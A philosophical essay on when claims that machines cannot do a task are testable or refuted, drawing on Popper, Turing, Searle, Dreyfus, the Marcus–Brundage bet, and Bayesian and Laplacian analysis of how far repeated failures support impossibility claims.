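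There is a strong argument that this is the AI effect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI for decades. According to Yudkowsky, the Riemann hypothesis was the challenge people had most often named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI, so nobody can say that enthusiasts picked it afterwards because it suited machines. But Marcus has made claims that evidence could count against. He says that current AI could not have found the proof on its own, and a current model could refute that by finding one without guidance. He also predicted in 2024 that methods relying on formal checking would help mathematics more than other fields. Equally fast progress in a field without proof checkers would count against that prediction.

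### Thoughts and emotions felt

Turing suspected that many complaints about what machines cannot do were disguised complaints about consciousness. A sceptic who rejects every method because it is mechanical is not really objecting to the machine's performance.

In a 1949 lecture, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said he would not accept that a machine equals a brain until it could produce a sonnet or a piece of music "because of thoughts and emotions felt, and not by the chance fall of symbols", and know that it had written it. Language models now write sonnets on request, but no sonnet, however good, can show that thoughts and emotions caused it. Jefferson also ruled out in advance any machine that merely signalled a feeling, calling such signalling "an easy contrivance".

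Turing replied by imagining an oral examination. The examiner asks the writer of a sonnet whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day", and the writer answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the writer says nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the writer replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call a machine an easy contrivance if it kept up answers like these. If Jefferson still refused to say that the machine thought, he would have no better grounds for saying that other people did, since he couldn't observe their feelings either. Turing thought most people would rather accept the test than be forced into that position.

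The reply shows that if Jefferson applied his demand to everyone, he could not conclude that other people have feelings either, but this doesn't refute him. He could have answered that other people have brains like his, so when they behave as he does, he has some reason to think they feel as he does. A machine that learned to talk from human writing would talk about feelings whether or not it had any. The two sides disagree about whether that difference matters, and a machine that wrote better sonnets would not settle the disagreement.

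The philosopher John Searle went further and assumed from the start that a program could answer questions as well as a person. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) he imagined himself, knowing no Chinese, shut in a room with an English rule book for handling Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions, and by following the rules he passes back answers that nobody can tell from a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word. He argued that a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so running even the right program is not enough for understanding. He still accepted that machines can think, since he took the brain to be a machine.

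No chatbot can refute Searle by talking well, because his argument already assumes perfect conversation. His critics have had to attack the argument itself. The best-known reply is that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese, even though the man does not. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, and would still understand no Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that his head would then contain a second system, which does understand.

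Such a claim can be meaningful even though no experiment bears on it. Popper proposed falsifiability as a test of whether a claim is scientific, not whether it is meaningful, and he thought that purely metaphysical ideas, such as ancient atomism, had been of the greatest importance for science. But someone who holds Searle's view cannot cite a chatbot's blunders as support for it, because fluent conversation would not count as evidence against it.

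### What Dreyfus said computers can't do

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who taught at MIT in the 1960s, expected machines to fail in ways everybody could see. In *Alchemy and AI*, a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, he argued that human skill rests on an unconscious sense of what matters in a situation, which formal rules cannot capture. He mocked AI researchers' predictions and especially their chess programs, writing that none of the programs could play even amateur chess and that a ten-year-old had beaten the leading one.

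In 1967 Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, arranged for Dreyfus to play Mac Hack, a new chess program by Richard Greenblatt. Dreyfus lost, and a bulletin of the Association for Computing Machinery announced that the machine could beat him. People have told the story ever since as the refutation of a man who said computers would never play chess.

Dreyfus rightly protested in print that he had said no such thing. His remark about amateur chess was about the programs of 1965, so no later program could prove it false. But he had also given a reason to expect chess programs to struggle. A human player, he argued, first zeroes in on a promising part of the board and then counts out moves, whereas a program that only counts out moves faces a number of possibilities that grows exponentially. He sorted intelligent activities into four areas and put chess in the third, which he thought machines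 could manage only in part. Mac Hack did little to weaken this argument, but Deep Blue weakened it a great deal because it beat the champion mainly by counting out moves.

His fourth area contained activities without formal rules, such as solving riddles and translating ordinary language in context, and he called it totally intractable for digital computers. As a claim about all digital computers, this is clearly refutable, and language models have refuted it. But most of his arguments were against symbolic AI, the attempt to build intelligence out of explicit rules and symbols that people write down. Nobody wrote down the rules by which a language model translates, so the models are not counterexamples to this narrower claim. Some would even say they support it, since researchers succeeded only after they stopped trying to write the rules. In 2007, before any of these models existed, Dreyfus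 said, "I figure I won and it's over—they've given up." That was a reasonable verdict on symbolic AI, but not on computers in general, and "computers" was the word he had used in the title of his best-known book.

Dreyfus published the book in 1972 as *What Computers Can't Do* and called the 1992 edition *What Computers Still Can't Do*. Judged by the title alone, he had retreated to a weaker claim. "Can't" naturally covers computers that nobody has built yet, while "still can't" describes the computers of 1992. A reader could have checked the newer claim that year, and a success in 1993 would not have made it false.

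Dreyfus made a bolder claim in the new introduction than in the title. By then many researchers had turned from written rules to neural networks, which learn from examples. He extended his doubts to these networks, arguing that one would probably not generalise as people do unless it shared something of their needs, desires and bodies. This new claim ruled out a possible result, as Popper's rule requires. Language models, which have no bodies or hunger, are strong evidence against it, although a defender can still dispute whether they generalise "as people do".

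Dreyfus asked his opponents to take the same risk. He complained that AI researchers treated their assumptions about the mind as axioms, when each was "one hypothesis among others, to be tested by the success of such work".

### Promises without a date

"Some machine will one day do X" is an existential claim, so no failure can refute it. In *The Self and Its Brain* (1977), written with the neurophysiologist John Eccles, Popper criticized a similar claim, that brain research will eventually explain the mind in purely physical terms. He called this view "promissory materialism" and objected that it was a prophecy about future discoveries, not a theory that anybody could examine now. An AI enthusiast who answers every failure with "not yet" is making the same kind of promise.

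Dreyfus complained that the optimists mistook a first success for the first step on a continuous road, which he called the first-step fallacy. He liked a comparison by his brother Stuart, an engineer, who said it was like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree had made progress towards landing on the moon. The complaint is fair in that an early success does not verify the promise, but it doesn't refute the promise either, and people did eventually reach the moon by other means.

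Simon, at least, gave a date for his predictions. In 1957 he predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. None of this had happened by 1967, so Dreyfus could say that Simon was wrong, and Simon could not answer "not yet". The chess prediction came true thirty years late, and the theorem prediction later still. Simon's critics were right about his timetable, but nothing that happened in 1967 could have shown whether he was right about what computers could eventually do.

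In *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI* (2024), Aaronson suggested a broader promise, the "Game Over Thesis". According to this thesis, it is only a matter of years before AI of the current kind matches or beats the best human performance on any task with a reasonably objective measure of success, provided that people can give it enough examples of success and failure. After the Riemann proof, Yudkowsky likewise expected the methods to make AI very good at anything that people can definitely test.

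The thesis is more definite than "machines will one day do everything". It covers only tasks with a score, not kindness or good taste, and only the current kind of AI, so a defender can't reply that some unknown future invention will do the job. Its weak point is the phrase "a matter of years". If the best human players of some game still beat every AI in 2040, a defender could ask for a few more years or say that nobody had given the AI enough examples. If the thesis said "ten years" instead, and people agreed on how many examples are enough, one such game would refute it. Events since 2024 have strongly supported the thesis but have not verified it, because there is no end to the tasks that people could score.

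### What a date does for both sides

A dated claim is a prediction about whether a machine will do a task by a stated date, so the outcome can prove either the optimist or the sceptic wrong.

Turing predicted that computers would do well at the imitation game by around 2000. By then the Loebner Prize, an annual contest based on the game, had run for nearly a decade, and no program in it had come near the standard he set. The forecast failed, but its failure did not refute the undated claim that some computer would one day do this well.

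Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, tested that claim in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). They recruited 126 of the university's students and 158 people from Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Each interrogator exchanged typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person. Jones and Bergen tested GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1 both with and without a prompt to act as an introverted young person who knew internet slang. For comparison, they also tested GPT-4o without that prompt and ELIZA, a simple chat program from the 1960s.

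| Machine | Interrogator took the machine for the person | Interrogator was right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with character | 73% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1, with character | 56% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1, no character | 38% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5, no character | 36% | 64% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o, no character | 21% | 79% |

Turing's limit was 70 per cent in the last column, so both models met it even without the character. With the character, interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human far more often than they picked the actual human. Turing's standard was modest, since a machine can meet it even if interrogators identify it correctly in most games. ELIZA, which mostly turns the user's sentences into questions, missed it by only seven points.

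Turing had also expected about a billion binary digits of storage to be enough. Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and storing them at sixteen binary digits each takes about 6,500 times that much. A billion could still be enough, because somebody may yet write a far smaller program. Without the deadline of 2000, then, no failure to write one could refute this part of the forecast either.

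Turing also predicted that by the end of the century people would be able to speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". Nobody could have graded this prediction as confidently as his other one for the same date, because he did not say how many contradictions would prove it wrong.

A date does not make a forecast testable unless the forecast also defines the task. In October 2026 the State of AI Report, the investor Nathan Benaich's yearly survey, made nine forecasts for the following twelve months. One of them, in State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), is that Visa or Mastercard will introduce a rule on who is liable for purchases made by AI agents, which anybody will be able to check. Another is only "AGI 2027", where AGI means artificial general intelligence. Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the report grades its own forecasts every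 year but did not define this one. Lee contrasts it with a panel of experts and forecasters who define AGI as outperforming the top tenth of experts at 90 per cent of non-physical work, for no more than five times what a person would cost. The panel's median date was 2050. Without a definition for the earlier forecast, nobody can tell how much of the apparent 23-year gap is a disagreement about AI.

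The mathematician Daniel Litt accepted a much clearer bet in March 2025. According to Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, the other side bet that within five years AI would be able to produce number theory papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, for at most $100,000 of computing each. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* reports that Litt had conceded by August 2026, more than three years before the deadline. A sceptic who had said only that AI would never do serious mathematics, without setting a standard, a price or a date, could have kept arguing about what "serious" meant.

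Taylor's collection includes a smaller case like Turing's. In 2024 an enthusiast gave a 60 per cent chance that, in 2025, one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. None did, but less than eleven months after the deadline a rival company's models helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of the seven.

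### The bet that ends in 2027

Marcus and Brundage set a date and a list of ten tasks, with a panel of judges to interpret the list. The first six tasks are to follow a new film, follow a new novel, write brief biographies and obituaries without making anything up, master a new video game within hours, write sound legal briefs, and produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description. The last four are to write Pulitzer-calibre books, write Oscar-calibre screenplays, make Nobel-calibre discoveries, and turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. They left out tasks that need a body, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, because they didn't want the result to depend on advances in hardware. Both agreed beforehand that success at eight of the ten would be strong evidence of generality, so it would be hard for Marcus to say afterwards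 that such a success meant nothing.

They have since clarified the wording. The obituaries must match those in the *New York Times* in length and quality. Litt objected to the task about proofs, and Marcus and Brundage softened it after he discussed it with Ernest Davis, the computer scientist who devised it. A system now has to convert twenty papers from different areas of mathematics and get all twenty right, and the papers must rest on results that formal libraries already contain or nearly contain. Nobody could make "Pulitzer-caliber" as precise. The term is still vague, but this can no longer prevent a result because the judges will have to decide what it means.

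In January 2025, soon after the bet began, 54 forecasters on the site Metaculus together gave Marcus an 83 per cent chance of winning (*Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*). Marcus (2025), in *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, added an earlier checkpoint, predicting that no single system would manage more than four of the tasks by the end of that year, and that perhaps none would manage any reliably. He later counted this prediction as correct in *six or seven predictions for ai 2026*. Marcus was grading his own forecast, but Taylor also judged it correct, while allowing that AI could perhaps pass the reading task.

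That count is now a year old, and AI has improved quickly since. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with actual progress over the eighteen months up to October 2026. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, and only the heads of AI companies mostly overestimated it, though not by much. This is a reason to distrust the early odds on Marcus, but it doesn't show that AI has done any particular task.

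As of early December 2026, the bet is still open. The Riemann proof is the most impressive result so far that might bear on it, but it may not count. The task about discoveries, like those about books and screenplays, allows only "little or no human involvement", and Marcus has said that Alpöge's guidance was extensive and that the proof has so far produced no new techniques. The task about converting proofs looks more promising for Brundage, since AI systems now write many formal proofs, but the bet requires twenty out of twenty.

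To win, Brundage needs AI systems to manage eight of the ten tasks. Even if they manage all of the first six, they must also manage two of the last four, which are the proofs, a Pulitzer-calibre pair of books, an Oscar-calibre screenplay and a Nobel-calibre discovery. At least one of the two must therefore meet a "calibre" standard, so the result may well depend on how the judges interpret the words that Marcus and Brundage left to them.

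## How far repeated failure supports an impossibility claim

Failures cannot verify an impossibility claim that has no date, but they can support it. The strength of that support depends on the detection chance, *q*, the probability that a success would have appeared by now if the task were possible. The absence of a success is strong support if one would almost certainly have appeared, but means very little if nobody has seriously tried.

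### The odds after no success

Suppose that no machine has done X so far. If X is impossible, this was bound to happen. If X is possible, it had a probability of only 1 − *q*. By Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, we multiply the odds by the ratio of these two probabilities:

odds on "impossible" now = odds on "impossible" before × 1/(1 − *q*).

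Counting cases gives the same answer without the theorem. Suppose there are 200 tasks, of which 100 are possible for machines and 100 are impossible, so the odds start out even. If *q* is 0.2, machines will by now have done 20 of the possible tasks, and 100 of the 180 left undone, or 56 per cent, are impossible. If *q* is 0.9, machines will have done 90, and 100 of the remaining 110, or 91 per cent, are impossible.

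| Probability of "impossible" beforehand | After no success, *q* = 0.2 | *q* = 0.5 | *q* = 0.9 | *q* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 18% | 53% | 92% |
| 50% | 56% | 67% | 91% | 99% |
| 90% | 92% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |

Two people can therefore agree about the failures, agree about *q*, and still disagree about the claim because they started from different probabilities. A valid success removes this disagreement. It has no chance of happening if X is impossible, so it multiplies the odds by zero, and they end at zero from any row of the table. (A mere report of a success may be mistaken, so it only lowers the odds.)

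Strictly speaking, absence of evidence is evidence of absence, as the essays collected at Read the Sequences explain. The probability we give a claim before a test must equal the average of the probabilities we would give it after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. If one result would lower the probability, the other must raise it. A test of an impossibility claim therefore usually makes the claim slightly more probable and occasionally refutes it. Suppose the claim has even odds of being true and, if it is false, a test has a 20 per cent chance of success (*q* = 0.2). There is then a 10 per cent chance of seeing a success, which would reduce the claim's probability to zero, and a 90 per cent chance of seeing none, which would raise it to about 56 per cent. The weighted average is still 50 per cent.

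The odds stay finite as long as *q* is below 1. For a claim about all machines that could ever exist, *q* is always below 1, because a possible task may need a machine that nobody has built yet.

Several failures can be stronger evidence of impossibility than one. If X is possible and each of ten attempts has a 20 per cent chance of succeeding, they all fail with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. So *q*, the chance of at least one success, is about 0.89, and the odds on "impossible" rise about ninefold. But this assumes the attempts are independent. Suppose instead that all ten used one method, which has a 20 per cent chance of being right for the task and always works if it is. Then they succeed or fail together, so *q* is still 0.2 and the last nine failures add no evidence to the first.

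### Laplace and ninety-nine failures

Often people have only a count of failures and no obvious value for *q*. In 1774 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a way to get probabilities from a count alone. In *The Rule of Succession*, Zabell (1989) traces the long argument about this method.

Laplace's method assumes that every try has the same unknown chance of failing. Before the first try, it treats every value of that chance from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. Statisticians call the probabilities that someone starts with a prior, and this one, the uniform prior, seems only to admit ignorance.

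Under the uniform prior, every possible number of failures is equally likely. In 99 tries there can be anywhere from 0 to 99 failures, which is 100 possibilities, so the probability that all 99 tries fail is 1/100. Similarly, the probability that all tries fail is 1/101 for 100 tries and 1/200 for 199 tries.

Now suppose that 99 tries have in fact failed. To find the probability that more failures follow, we divide the probability of the longer run by the probability of the run we have already seen:

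- The next try fails with probability (1/101) ÷ (1/100) = 100/101, or about 99 per cent.
- The next 100 tries all fail with probability (1/200) ÷ (1/100) = 1/2, or 50 per cent.
- The next million tries all fail with probability of about 1 in 10,000.
- The probability that every future try fails, with no limit on their number, is zero.

Laplace's own example was the sunrise. He counted 1,826,213 days in the 5,000 years of recorded history and concluded that anyone could bet 1,826,214 to 1 on the sun rising tomorrow. People have laughed at this ever since, mostly because the odds seem too low. More strangely, the same assumption implies only an even chance that the sun will rise every day for the next 5,000 years.

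According to Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, Laplace recognised that his rule of succession does not apply when other knowledge suggests that a general law may hold. Augustus De Morgan, who promoted Laplace's work in England, considered 100 cases that had all agreed and 1,000 that nobody had examined. The rule gave odds of 1,000 to 101 against all the rest agreeing. De Morgan admitted that this was "at variance with all our notions" and treated such probabilities of agreement as minimum values that other knowledge might raise.

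The zero comes from the prior, not from evidence about machines. Laplace's prior spreads probability evenly over infinitely many failure rates, so no single rate gets any of it. "X is impossible" requires a failure rate of exactly 100 per cent, so the prior gives it a probability of zero. Evidence that multiplies those odds by 100, or by a million, leaves them at zero. Bayesian Spectacles' *A Free Course Book on Bayesian Inference* describes this as a denial, without evidence, that any general law is ever true. Anyone who adopts the uniform prior to be neutral about an impossibility claim has therefore rejected the claim before the first try.

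### Giving "impossible" a share of the prior

In 1918 the philosopher C. D. Broad got much the same result for a finite collection. If a bag holds *n* balls and the first *m* drawn are all black, Laplace's assumption makes the probability that the whole bag is black (*m* + 1)/(*n* + 1), which is small unless most of the balls have been drawn. Zabell notes that contemporaries saw this as a serious setback for attempts to justify induction by probability.

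The mathematician Dorothy Wrinch and the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys replied the next year, in *On Some Aspects of the Theory of Probability*, that people seldom have grounds for a uniform prior. Green balls are rare, so it would be absurd to think a bag as likely to contain only green balls as none. Similar things also tend to occur together, so bags of a single colour are more likely than Laplace's assumption allows. The remedy is to set aside part of the prior for the general law itself. Etz and Wagenmakers (2017), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test*, credit this idea to three papers Wrinch and Jeffreys wrote between 1919 and 1923. The British scientist J. B. S. Haldane worked out a simple version in 1932, with half the prior on the law and the other half spread evenly over all possible failure rates.

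The 99 failures were certain if X is impossible and had a probability of 1/100 if X is possible, by the calculation above. The detection chance is therefore 99/100, and the odds on "impossible" rise by a factor of 100, from even to 100 to 1. That is a probability of 100/101, or about 99 per cent.

With the uniform prior, 99 per cent was only the probability that the next try would fail. Here it is the probability that X is impossible, and so that every future try will fail.

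| After 99 failures, the probability that ... | Uniform prior | Half the prior on "impossible" |
|---|---|---|
| the next try fails | 99% | 99.99% |
| the next 100 tries all fail | 50% | 99.5% |
| every future try fails | 0% | 99% |

The two columns describe the same machines and failures. Anyone who concludes from 99 failures that a task is almost certainly impossible, or still almost certainly possible, is partly stating their prior.

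The half of the prior that is not on "impossible" matters as well. Spreading it evenly over all failure rates amounts to assuming that if machines can do X at all, they will succeed in half their tries on average. For a hard task this is far too generous. Wagenmakers and colleagues extend Haldane's calculation to priors on which successes are rarer. If we start from even odds again, 99 failures then have these effects:

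| Average success rate if X is possible | Detection chance after 99 tries | Probability that X is impossible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.99 | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.92 | 92% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.50 | 67% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.09 | 52% |

If we expect a possible task to yield to about one try in a thousand, 99 failures barely count.

No calculation shows that an impossibility claim should start with a probability of a half rather than a tenth or a thousandth. Wrinch and Jeffreys wrote in 1919 that experience alone cannot give a reasonable probability to a law without exceptions, and that "some further datum is required". For perpetual motion machines, the rest of physics provides that datum. Nobody has a comparable theory for most tasks that people have said machines will never do, so starting at a half is only a convention.

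### Later machines differ from earlier ones

These calculations all assume that the attempts are exchangeable, which, as Zabell explains, means that reordering the results would not change their probability. Results from successive machines clearly don't meet this condition. A hundred failures before a success is ordinary in invention, but it would be very odd for a hundred newer machines to fail after one had succeeded. The leading models' failures on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 were a poor guide to results in November, when a model scored 100 per cent.

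Mathematicians know the problem from Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Computers have checked every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸ and found no exception, but nearly all even numbers are far larger than these. Similarly, all the machines people have tried so far may be small compared with those they will build later.

Wrinch and Jeffreys showed that if every ball in a bag is equally likely to be drawn, a large sample probably has about the same mix of colours as the bag, even if it is only a tiny part of it. The machines tried so far are a poor guide to those that could exist because people build the weaker ones first, not simply because they have tried very few. Even a fair sample of failures would show only that successes are rare, and one success is enough to refute an impossibility claim. Wrinch and Jeffreys said of crows that seeing a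 great many black ones entitles us to infer that few are any other colour, but leaves room for an albino.

Turing thought that most of the claims on his list came from this kind of reasoning, which he called "scientific induction". People had seen thousands of machines that were ugly, built for one narrow purpose, and useless for even a slightly different one, and they unconsciously concluded that all machines must be like this. But many of these limits came from the machines' very small storage. Turing recalled that a few years earlier, people who were told what digital computers could do, but not how they worked, had refused to believe it. He compared such reasoning to that of English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

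Turing thought induction could support a reliable conclusion, but only from a very large and varied range of cases. The machines whose failures he described all had little storage, so their failures were good evidence about other such machines but very weak evidence about machines with a great deal of storage.

The mathematician Ada Lovelace wrote in 1842 that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished, "has no pretensions to originate anything". Turing agreed that the evidence she had gave her no reason to think otherwise. But the Engine was a universal computer, so a large and fast enough version could have imitated any digital computer that originates things, if such a computer is possible. In this sense the Engine may already have had the ability that Lovelace denied it. More generally, if one digital computer can do a task, every sufficiently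 large and fast one can do it with the right programme. A single success therefore shows that the task is possible for all of them, but a failed run shows only that one programme did not work, and a different programme might succeed on the same computer.

The rule for *q* can take these doubts into account. Suppose that if X is possible, there is a 50 per cent chance that present machines can do it and a 50 per cent chance that only later ones can. Even a perfect search of what present machines can do then has a detection chance of 0.5. If the probability that X is impossible starts at 50 per cent, the search's failure raises it to 67 per cent. More tries with the same machines cannot raise it further. To get stronger support for the claim, people have to build better machines and see them fail too.

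### "We have searched enough"

Turing also answered the argument that people cannot be machines because no set of rules tells them what to do in every situation. He agreed that rules of conduct, such as stopping at red lights, do not cover every situation. But he distinguished them from laws of behaviour, which describe how a human body reacts, such as by squeaking when pinched. The only evidence against complete laws of this kind is the failure to find them, and Turing knew of no circumstances in which we could say, "We have searched enough. There are no such laws."

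He was talking about laws of human behaviour, not about what machines can do. But "there are no such laws" has the same logical form as "there is no machine that does X", and people support both by pointing to a search that found nothing.

To show that such a search can mislead, Turing described a small programme he had set up on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage. Given a sixteen-figure number, it returned another within two seconds. The programme was simply a definite rule for producing these results, yet Turing defied anyone to learn enough from them to predict the result for an untried number.

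Turing allowed a thousand years as a reasonable time to find a machine's laws by observation. At two seconds a reply, searchers could test this programme on only about one in 600,000 of the sixteen-figure numbers in that time. If Turing was right that those replies would not help them predict the rest, they would still be guessing, so we could not be sure of finding the laws of everything that has them.

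In this case the detection chance, *q*, is close to zero even though the thing people are looking for exists. If *q* is 0.001, a failed search raises the probability that the thing doesn't exist from 50 per cent to only 50.03 per cent. The searchers might well feel that a thousand years of failure should count for more, because they can't tell a hopeless search from a thorough one when both find nothing.

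The programme proves that *q* can be tiny, but not that it always is. Turing presumably wrote it to be hard to predict, and many searches do find what is there. His remark is right if "enough" means enough to be certain, but some failed searches still give us reason to think that the thing is missing.

### How philosophers read the same failures

Suppose 99 serious attempts at X have failed. Philosophers who accept the same facts disagree about how much, if at all, these failures support the claim that no machine can do X.

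Popper would say that the claim is corroborated if the attempts were severe tests, by which he meant sincere efforts to refute it where it was most likely to fail. The number of tests matters much less. He judged the physicist Robert Millikan's value for the electron's charge to be better corroborated than the statement that all crows are black, even though the statement about crows has far more instances in its favour. Millikan's value was so precise that a test could easily have gone against it. Popper also thought that repeating the same kind of test soon adds little, while a test in a new field can add a great deal. On this view, a hundred more failed attempts by users to get the same chatbot to do X would hardly strengthen the claim. A failed attempt with a new kind of machine, by a team that badly wanted it to work, could strengthen it considerably.

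But Popper denied that corroboration makes a claim probable. He argued that in an infinite universe any universal law has a probability of zero, and that no finite amount of evidence can raise it. For an impossibility claim about AI to be true, every machine in an unlimited series must fail. Even if each machine independently had a 99 per cent chance of failing, the probability that a thousand would all fail is about 0.004 per cent, and for an unlimited number it is zero.

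The weak point of this argument is its assumption that the machines fail independently. If some common cause makes X impossible, the machines all fail together, and the probabilities do not shrink in this way. Popper replied that assuming a common cause adds a hypothesis about the world, which logic alone cannot justify. He also pointed out that different laws can fit all the results so far but imply different results for the next trial. "No machine will ever do X" and "no machine will do X before 2040" fit every failure up to now equally well, so the failures are not evidence for one over the other.

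Popper was right that logic alone doesn't give an impossibility claim a positive probability. But assigning it a probability of zero is also a strong assumption, and people often have other knowledge to draw on. Popper's corroboration also doesn't help much with practical decisions, because it describes only how a claim has stood up to tests so far. Someone deciding whether to spend ten years trying to build a machine that does X needs to know how likely it is to work.

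The philosopher Rudolf Carnap tried to build a logic of probability, and in an infinite domain his system also gave universal laws a probability of zero. Unlike Popper, he thought that past instances make the next one more probable. Popper reports that Carnap concluded science could do without laws even in making predictions, though they were convenient to include in textbooks. Applied to the 99 failures, Carnap's system gives roughly the same result as Laplace's rule: the next attempt will probably fail too, but the claim that no attempt will ever succeed has a probability of zero. For many purposes only the next attempt matters. A court that needs an interpreter this month does not need to know what machines will do in 2100. But Carnap's answer does not help someone who wants to know whether the impossibility claim itself is true.

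Bayesians in the tradition of Wrinch and Jeffreys give the impossibility claim a positive prior probability and apply the rule. The 99 failures then support the claim by a factor of 1/(1 − *q*), which may be large or negligible. Of these views, only this one gives the claim itself a probability that evidence can raise, but it requires someone to supply the prior.

The philosopher of science Elliott Sober has used Bayesian reasoning to explain why the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is popular although it is false. When finding evidence was unlikely anyway, not finding it makes so little difference that people treat it as none. Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, calls this the Probabilistic View and takes examples from the study of the deep past. Palaeontologists thought that the coelacanth, a fish missing from later fossil records,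 had died out in the Cretaceous period, until somebody caught a live one off South Africa in 1938. By contrast, the Scottish geologist Dugald Bell, whom a colleague credited with the slogan in 1895, argued two years later that the sea had never covered a certain stretch of land, because it would have left traces all over the country and there were hardly any. His argument was consistent with the slogan because he expected a sea to leave far more evidence than a rare fish does.

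Sober also insists that scientists test a hypothesis against specific rivals, not against its bare denial. The 99 failures count against the rival "present machines can do X and usually succeed", but not against "only machines with a thousand times more memory can do X", because that rival also predicts them. So a sceptic who cites the failures should say which rival they are meant to count against.

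Brewer thinks the Probabilistic View leaves something out. Some geologists argue that plate tectonics began late in the earth's history because certain rocks are missing from earlier periods, even though rocks that old might well not have survived. Brewer defends them because taking the absence seriously gives researchers a framework for investigating related assumptions, such as how fast the rocks erode. Sceptics about AI could use the same defence. If they treat repeated failures as evidence, optimists have to explain the failures, perhaps as the result of too little memory or the wrong training, and researchers can test these explanations. This is a good reason to investigate the failures, but it doesn't make the impossibility claim more probable.

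Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, holds that evidence supports a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test, one that would probably have shown the claim to be false if it were false. Popper's severity depended partly on how sincerely people had tried, whereas Mayo's is a property of the test that can often be calculated. For an impossibility claim, it is roughly the detection chance, *q*. If *q* is 0.2, a Bayesian who began at even odds moves to 56 per cent and reports slight support. Mayo would say that the claim has not really been tested and that nobody should count the result in its favour. For her, severity also depends on which claim is being tested. The 99 failures may be a severe test of "present machines rarely do X when people use them in this way", but not of "no machine can ever do X", because the attempts would have failed even if a machine built in 2060 could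 do X.

### Agreeing on the detection chance

Sceptics who look back on a record of failures have a reason to set *q* high, and optimists have a reason to set it low. If one side says 0.9 and the other 0.2, the same failures take even odds to 91 per cent or to 56. They can narrow the gap by splitting *q* into parts and estimating each part separately, on the assumption that X is possible:

| Question | Example estimate |
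|---|---|
| Has anybody made a serious attempt? | 0.9 |
| Are present machines capable of X? | 0.4 |
| If so, would a serious attempt have succeeded? | 0.6 |
| Would the public have heard of the success? | 0.9 |

Multiplying the four estimates gives a *q* of about 0.19, which raises a 50 per cent probability that X is impossible to 55 per cent. Each estimate after the first must assume a yes to every earlier question. In this example the second estimate lowers *q* the most, so two people who disagree about X would do best to discuss that question. The last question matters because a company may not disclose a success.

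Researchers can also check how well a search works on tasks that turned out to be possible. In Epoch AI's test of August 2026, the models settled only two of the open conjectures, but people and machines had solved 17 within three months. The test therefore found at most about one in eight of those solutions. If someone had thought it 50 per cent likely that no machine could settle a particular conjecture, the models' failure to settle it would have raised that probability to no more than about 53 per cent. Even this may be too high for the conjectures that are still open, since the 17 were probably among the easier ones.

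The rule can also be used in reverse, to work out the detection chance that a person's confidence implies. If someone started at even odds and the failures alone have made them 95 per cent sure that X is impossible, their odds are now 19 to 1, which requires a *q* of about 0.95. An opponent can then ask whether there was really a 95 per cent chance that a success would have appeared by now if X is possible, which is a more definite question than whether X is impossible.

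It is best to agree on *q* before the result is known. Suppose an optimist sets *q*, the chance that a machine will do X within two years if X is possible, at 80 per cent. If two years pass without a success, the odds that X is impossible rise fivefold on the optimist's own estimate, so a probability of 50 per cent becomes 83 per cent. An optimist who then says that the machines were too small is lowering *q* in hindsight. The lower figure may be correct, but it needs some evidence other than the failure itself.

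## What failed tests of one model show

In 1949 the physicist Douglas Hartree wrote that electronic machines might one day learn, but that the machines "constructed or projected at the time" did not seem to have this ability. Turing agreed with Hartree when he replied to Ada Lovelace's remark about the Analytical Engine. He pointed out that Hartree had not said the machines lacked the ability, only that Lovelace had no evidence of it.

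Lovelace wrote that the Engine could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". That limit depends on what programmers know as well as on the machine, so a failure may be caused by the instructions.

### One model, any number of setups

"This model cannot do X" is about one machine that already exists, but as in the example of P versus NP, people can vary the prompt, the tools and the running time. They can also train the model further. Call a particular combination of these a setup, and write D(*m*, *s*) for "model *m* does X in setup *s*". The claim about the model is then

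∀s ¬D(*m*, *s*), "for every setup s, m does not do X in s".

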